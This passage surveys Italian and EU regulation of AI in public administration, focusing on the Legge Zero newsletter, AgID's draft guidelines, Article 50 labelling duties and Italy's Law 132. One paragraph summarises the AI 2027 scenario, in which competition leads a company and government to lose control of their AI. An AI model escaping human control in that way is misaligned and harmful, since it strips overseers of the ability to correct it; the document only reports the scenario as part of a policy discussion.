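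These principles give the accountant a strong case. The municipality must explain how the program turned her contracts into points, which will reveal the part-time rule. It must also show that an official could have changed the ranking, and a signature on a list that nobody checked would be weak evidence of that. If most part-time workers in the field are women, the rule may also be discriminatory. Article 15 of the GDPR would help her get the data and, if no human took part in the decision, an explanation of the logic.

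She still has to deal with the 1990 law on administrative procedure, under which a court does not annul a decision for a breach of procedure or form if the administration had no discretion and the outcome plainly could not have been different. With the correct points she has 72 and overtakes the successful candidate, so the rule does not prevent annulment of the refusal. If the successful candidate had scored 75, the municipality could argue that its silence about the program made no difference. She would have to reply that an unexplained decision is more than a formal mistake, because without the explanation neither she nor the court could check the total.

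Human control is probably the hardest of the three principles to apply. An official with 5,000 applications and a deadline may never overrule the program, even if entitled to. Rossa, in *Note sul principio di non esclusività algoritmica*, calls the principle a "reservation of humanity" and proposes it as the guiding criterion for AI in public administration. Knowability is easier to achieve for a program like the teachers', because somebody wrote the rules and can explain them. A machine-learning system derives its own patterns from past data, and its source code may reveal little about why one applicant ranked below another.

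## Writing and teaching on AI regulation, 2023–2026

Belisario and Ricciulli wrote their chapter on algorithmic legality for lawyers and officials. In November 2023 they and several colleagues began writing about AI for a wider public in *Legge Zero* ("Law Zero"), a free weekly newsletter.

### How the newsletter began

The first issue of Legge Zero, *AI* (2023), came out just after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the weeks before, the G7 countries had agreed on a voluntary code for AI developers, governments had met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The writers thought even specialists might struggle to keep up.

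They also argued, and have largely maintained since, that legislators should decide what an office or a company must do to avoid prejudice or respect privacy. Charters of AI ethics had multiplied over the previous five years, and hardly anyone disagreed with their principles, such as transparency and human control, but the charters did not settle these practical requirements. The writers did not trust companies' voluntary commitments to settle them either. They expected legislating to be hard, because the rules had to come quickly, favour no particular technology and still make sense a few years later, and legislators lacked facts that companies usually keep to themselves, such as how they train their systems.

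The newsletter directory Reletter lists eight authors for *Legge Zero*. Belisario, Riccio and Adriana Peduto are partners in E-Lex. The others are Ricciulli, the lawyers Alessandro Greco and Alessia Greco, Stelio Pagnotta, who works in public communication, and Stefano Manca. In his own note there, Belisario calls himself a senior partner and, in his heart, "a nerd". Giorgio Tugnoli, publishing director of Maggioli, which published Belisario's 2009 book, recorded a first-anniversary message about why the newsletter was started.

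A typical issue has a long opening article, short news items, court decisions, a joke or two and often a voice message from a guest. The first guest was Guido Scorza, by then on the board of the data protection authority. In November 2024 the writers collected a year of opening articles in an e-book. In the anniversary issue, Legge Zero's *Diario di bordo* (2024), they wrote that as lawyers they had tried to avoid both enthusiasm and catastrophism about technology. They published issue 130 at the start of August 2026.

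### Belisario's own contributions

The newsletter is joint work, so its opinions are not necessarily Belisario's. A few contributions carry his name alone.

Belisario recorded a voice message for issue 33 of Legge Zero, *L'AI Act è stato pubblicato* (2024), which appeared after the EU published its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, on 12 July 2024. In the message, he explained why the AI Act concerns everyone, which readers often asked. One reason is that the Act places duties on both providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. A town council or an accountant can be a deployer without writing any code.

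In 2026 Belisario discussed "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools at work without telling their employer, with Massimo Fellini in *AIstories*, a video series from the news site StartupItalia. If an official pastes a resident's benefit application into a chatbot through a personal account, for example, the office has passed personal data to an outside company without a contract, a check or its managers' knowledge. Legge Zero's *Quanto sei trasparente?*, which recommended the interview, described shadow AI as creating legal risks that organisations have often never assessed.

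On 5 November 2026 Belisario took part in a debate in Rome on how organisations stay visible when people read an AI system's answer instead of search results. This matters for public bodies because a resident may never open the official page that the answer relies on. The consultancy Comin & Partners organised the debate. Radio Radicale's *Da SEO a GEO. Le nuove regole della visibilità nell'era dell'AI* (2026) lists him with a European Commission official, a professor and the presidents of two public agencies, among others.

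### AI in public offices

The newsletter Legge Zero presents AI as promising for public administration but raises concerns about the paperwork. Issue 62, *Saper scrivere un prompt (non basta)*, from February 2025, named the public sector as one where AI could bring immediate benefits. It cited Pair, a platform for civil servants in Singapore, which by one estimate had cut the time staff spent on their most routine tasks by 46 per cent.

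Their warning came from the United Kingdom, where the Home Office uses AI in immigration cases, including removals. Officials can simply accept the system's recommendation, but must write a detailed explanation if they reject it. Campaigners fear that this makes the decisions automatic in practice. Migrants are not told that an algorithm was used in their case, so they can hardly contest it. Italian courts require that a human be able to overrule the software, but the British example suggests that this power may offer little protection if using it takes an official an extra hour.

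Public bodies therefore need rules, and AgID had just published draft guidelines on adopting AI. The draft ran to 119 pages with annexes and was open for consultation until 20 March 2025. It was late and covered only adoption. AgID's three-year plan had called for guidelines on adopting, buying and developing AI during 2024, according to Legge Zero's *L'IA può scrivere le leggi?*.

It applied to administrations, companies under public control and operators of public services, and separated binding requirements from recommendations. Partly it restated existing law, above all the AI Act, but it also contained new requirements that would affect offices and their suppliers. It divided the life of an AI system into seven stages:

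1. planning and design;
2. collecting and processing data;
3. developing and training the model;
4. testing and validation;
5. putting the system into service;
6. operation and monitoring;
7. withdrawal.

A small town that wants a chatbot to answer questions about the waste tax would probably buy one and leave most of the third stage to the supplier. Someone at the town hall, who in many small towns already has another job, would still have to decide what the chatbot is for, test its answers against the town's own tariffs, watch for errors once it is running and plan what happens to the data when the contract ends.

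Legge Zero called this a paradox. Governments want AI to simplify administration, yet using it responsibly requires a compliance system that small and medium offices may find very hard to manage. Legge Zero asked for rules and guidelines that are easy to understand and apply, but did not name a requirement it would drop. This is the weak point of the argument, since each of the stages has an obvious purpose.

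In the draft, AgID also told administrations to train their staff in AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems or deal with their output with understanding. It distinguished this from mere awareness that AI exists and affects one's work.

### Training days and courses

In issue 75 of Legge Zero, *Pillola rossa o pillola blu?*, the newsletter's team announced two of its own training events for public bodies, called "CAIO Days", in Bologna on 5 June 2025 and in Turin on 26 June. A CAIO, or chief AI officer, directs an organisation's use of AI. The events were meant to give administrations practical tools for governing their use of AI.

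A short master's course on the same role followed, with a second edition that autumn. Legge Zero's *Gli eventi d'autunno di LeggeZero* (2025) describes six sessions, totalling 24 hours, on technology, law and organisation between 22 October and 10 November. The legal part covered the AI Act, the GDPR, the Digital Administration Code, AgID's guidelines and the new Italian law on AI. The course focused especially on the digital transition manager, whose job Belisario had taught in his earlier course for Maggioli. Many offices are likely to make that official responsible for AI instead of creating a new post.

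E-Lex lawyers also taught a webinar on how to comply with the Italian law. The team writes that compliance may be too burdensome for small offices, but it has a commercial interest in the subject because some members earn a living by helping with compliance. The complaint may still be right, and they probably know the burden better than most. They planned to hold their first free meeting with readers in a Rome bookshop on 1 December 2025.

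### Article 50 and the trouble with labels

Issue 130 covered Article 50 of the AI Act, whose transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The principle is that people must be told when they could mistake a machine for a person or artificial content for real content.

Providers must design chatbots and voice assistants so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless the context makes it obvious. If their systems generate or alter text, images, audio or video, providers must also put a machine-readable mark in the output, so that a social network, for example, can detect an AI-generated picture and label it. The newsletter gave 2 December 2026 as the starting date for the marking requirement.

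Deployers have to:

- inform people whom they expose to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation;
- disclose that an image, recording or video is a deepfake;
- disclose that AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of general interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

People must receive clear information no later than their first interaction or exposure. For plainly artistic or satirical works, a deployer may disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. Fines go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, though each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

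A municipality therefore has to label a realistic synthetic video of the mayor announcing school closures, but not a written notice drafted by AI if an official has checked it and taken responsibility for it.

The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July, thirteen days before the deadline. They require a deepfake label that people can notice without technical tools or any special action. Legge Zero applied this requirement to a Guess advertisement in the August 2025 issue of *Vogue*. An agency had used AI to create the advertisement's model from photographs of a real woman. A tiny line at the edge of the page disclosed this, but most readers found out only from a TikTok video. Legge Zero concluded that the line would not comply. By the eve of the deadline, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary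 code of practice on marking and labelling.

After explaining the duties, the writers turned to experiments on whether labels work. In two of these, with 7,579 participants in total, researchers showed people social media posts with deceptive synthetic images, some with a warning about AI and some without. The warning made people believe the posts' claims somewhat less. Its effect on whether they said they would share, like or comment on the post, or look for more information, was minimal and not statistically significant.

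In a study published in February 2026, 1,601 participants all read the same messages on matters of public interest. The researchers told some that a human expert had written them, told others that an expert AI system had, and gave the rest no author. The label made no significant difference to how much the messages persuaded people, how accurate they thought the messages were or whether they intended to share them.

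These results are weaker evidence against Article 50 than they may seem. A label tells readers that AI wrote a text, which can still be accurate, so a reader who still believes the text has not necessarily ignored the label. In the first study, the images were deceptive, and the label did make people more cautious. Both studies also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do in practice.

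In a study of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, labels reduced belief in both false and true claims illustrated with synthetic images. They could also make falsehoods without a label more believable, because people who see warnings on some content take the rest as genuine. Researchers call this effect implied authenticity. In thirteen other experiments, people and organisations that admitted using AI seemed less trustworthy. Publishers who obey the law may therefore lose credibility while those who evade it may gain some.

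The writers feared that labels could become like cookie banners, which people close without reading. None of the experiments, as the writers describe them, tests how people respond after seeing many labels, so this is only a guess, though a reasonable one. The writers wanted labels that distinguish a cloned voice from a recording with the background noise removed, or an unchecked text from a draft that a professional has rewritten and verified. They also wanted people to be able to find out, when it matters, who published the content, where to check its origin and whom to complain to. They called for a huge public AI literacy campaign because they had seen no advertisement or television programme explaining what to do when a label appears.

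The campaign is the easier proposal to defend. Finer labels would give readers more to take in and publishers more categories to get right, which is hard to reconcile with the call for simple rules in issue 62.

They ended by disclosing that they use generative AI to find news and papers, compare sources, translate, make images, test their arguments and correct drafts. The names at the top of each issue mean that humans are responsible for the mistakes, which is close to Article 50's condition for exempting a text from labelling.

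### Slow laws and fast technology

Issue 75 of Legge Zero, from May 2025, discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match human intelligence in all areas. The heads of the main AI companies expected it within two to five years. By comparison, the AI Act had taken three years to pass, and Italy's own AI bill was still not law more than a year after the government presented it. Legge Zero's anniversary issue, six months earlier, had noted that about 20 of the 27 member states had yet to name the authorities that would apply the Act.

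To show what was at stake, they summarised *AI 2027*, a scenario by a team under Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In one ending, competition pushes a company and its government to continue despite warnings, and they lose control of the AI. In the other, the United States and its allies pool their computing power, tighten supervision and keep control, though the writers noted that this ending leaves humanity's fate to a small committee. They concluded that rules and global governance would decide the outcome, and that professionals, companies and institutions should work out which limits to set instead of pretending that the technology needs none.

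A scenario cannot show that events will go this way, and this one describes prediction in the field as almost impossible. The legislative dates are better evidence and support the claim that lawmaking is slow. The article is vaguer about the remedy and does not propose a particular limit or specify who should enforce it.

A few weeks before, Legge Zero's *Inizia l'era della 'vibe legislation'* had rejected the idea of using AI to write laws faster. It discussed a plan by the United Arab Emirates to draft and revise legislation with AI, which officials expected to cut the time needed by 70 per cent. The writers objected that nobody could explain why such a law was worded one way rather than another, and that voters would not know whom to blame for a bad one. Parliamentary debate is slow, but it also lets opposing interests reach a compromise.

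Legge Zero gives the example of a law on stolen water meters that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed in 2023 without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. According to Legge Zero, a councillor got the text in 15 seconds from a 250-character prompt. The law gives the city thirty days to replace a meter, but no office had studied whether that was feasible, and a judge would have no preparatory papers showing what the council intended. Legge Zero accepts AI as an assistant to parliaments, provided that humans make the decisions.

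### The case for fewer rules

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, made the common objection that European regulation holds back innovation, as Legge Zero's *Il Summit sull'IA di cui avevamo bisogno* reported. A more searching version of this objection comes from someone who wants to protect rights as much as the newsletter's writers do.

In *Ridurre le norme non equivale a indebolire i diritti*, an article for Il Sole 24 Ore, Finocchiaro (2026) argues that the protection of rights depends on the quality and effectiveness of rules, not their number. In Finocchiaro's view, European digital law has become overabundant, fragmented and at times incoherent. Lawmakers try to write a rule for every situation, then add guidelines and codes to explain it, until people can no longer understand their protections. Finocchiaro also thinks this habit weakens responsibility.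 The GDPR was supposed to make organisations judge for themselves how to protect data and answer for the result, but they now look for "instructions for use".

She was writing about EU law in general, not about *Legge Zero*, although the newsletter's subtitle is "instructions for use". Her argument is still an objection to a programme of binding rules, detailed labels and official guidance.

The newsletter contains two partial replies. Legge Zero's *Dieci anni senza leggi sull'IA* (2025) conceded that the AI Act's demands for documentation, risk assessment and technical changes could be a significant cost for small firms, but noted that the Act gives 27 countries a single framework. In the United States, by contrast, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte warned that about a thousand bills pending in state legislatures could leave companies with rules too different to comply with. A single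 framework helps a company that sells across Europe but does little for a municipality, which works in one country and must also follow national law and AgID's guidelines.

The other reply is that a lack of rules can also cause harm. California's bar association admitted in 2025 that AI had helped produce 23 of the 171 questions in an exam for lawyers, and that it had not told candidates beforehand. Legge Zero commented that exempting an organisation from disclosure does not prevent later trouble, which may be far worse than the burden of disclosing. This single case does not show how often that happens.

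The two sides are fairly close on simplification but disagree about guidance. The newsletter argues for guidelines that a small office can follow, while Finocchiaro regards the demand for guidelines as part of the problem. Her approach suits an organisation with lawyers who can interpret a principle and defend their reading. A town clerk without a lawyer will probably either copy a neighbouring town or avoid AI altogether, so some guidance seems necessary, but 119 pages of it may have the same effect.

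### The rules for public bodies now

By late May 2026, EU lawmakers had finished negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Finocchiaro found little of substance in it beyond new bans on practices such as using AI to make fake nude images of people, and a new legal basis for correcting bias in AI systems.

Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 came into force on 10 October 2025. It allows public bodies to use AI to support their decisions, but a person must make the decision and remains responsible for it. These bodies must also let people find out how the system works and trace its use, much as the administrative courts had already required.

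The law names two national authorities, AgID and the national cybersecurity agency (ACN). A network of digital rights associations had objected that neither was truly independent of the government, and the European Commission had raised the same issue with Italy, according to Legge Zero.

Much of the law depends on later decrees. Bonsignore and Checcacci warned in *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA*, a note for the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, that its full effect and its fit with the AI Act would be clear only once the government had issued them. Ministers gave preliminary approval to a draft decree on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament on 3 July. The draft, the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), has 51 articles. Under it, ACN would supervise AI systems in general, with powers including unannounced inspections, and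 AgID would oversee the bodies that certify them. The data protection authority would supervise certain high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, border control and justice. The draft covers deployers as well as providers and expressly counts public authorities among them. When the government asked parliament to examine it urgently, the opinions of AgID, ACN and the data protection authority had not yet arrived.
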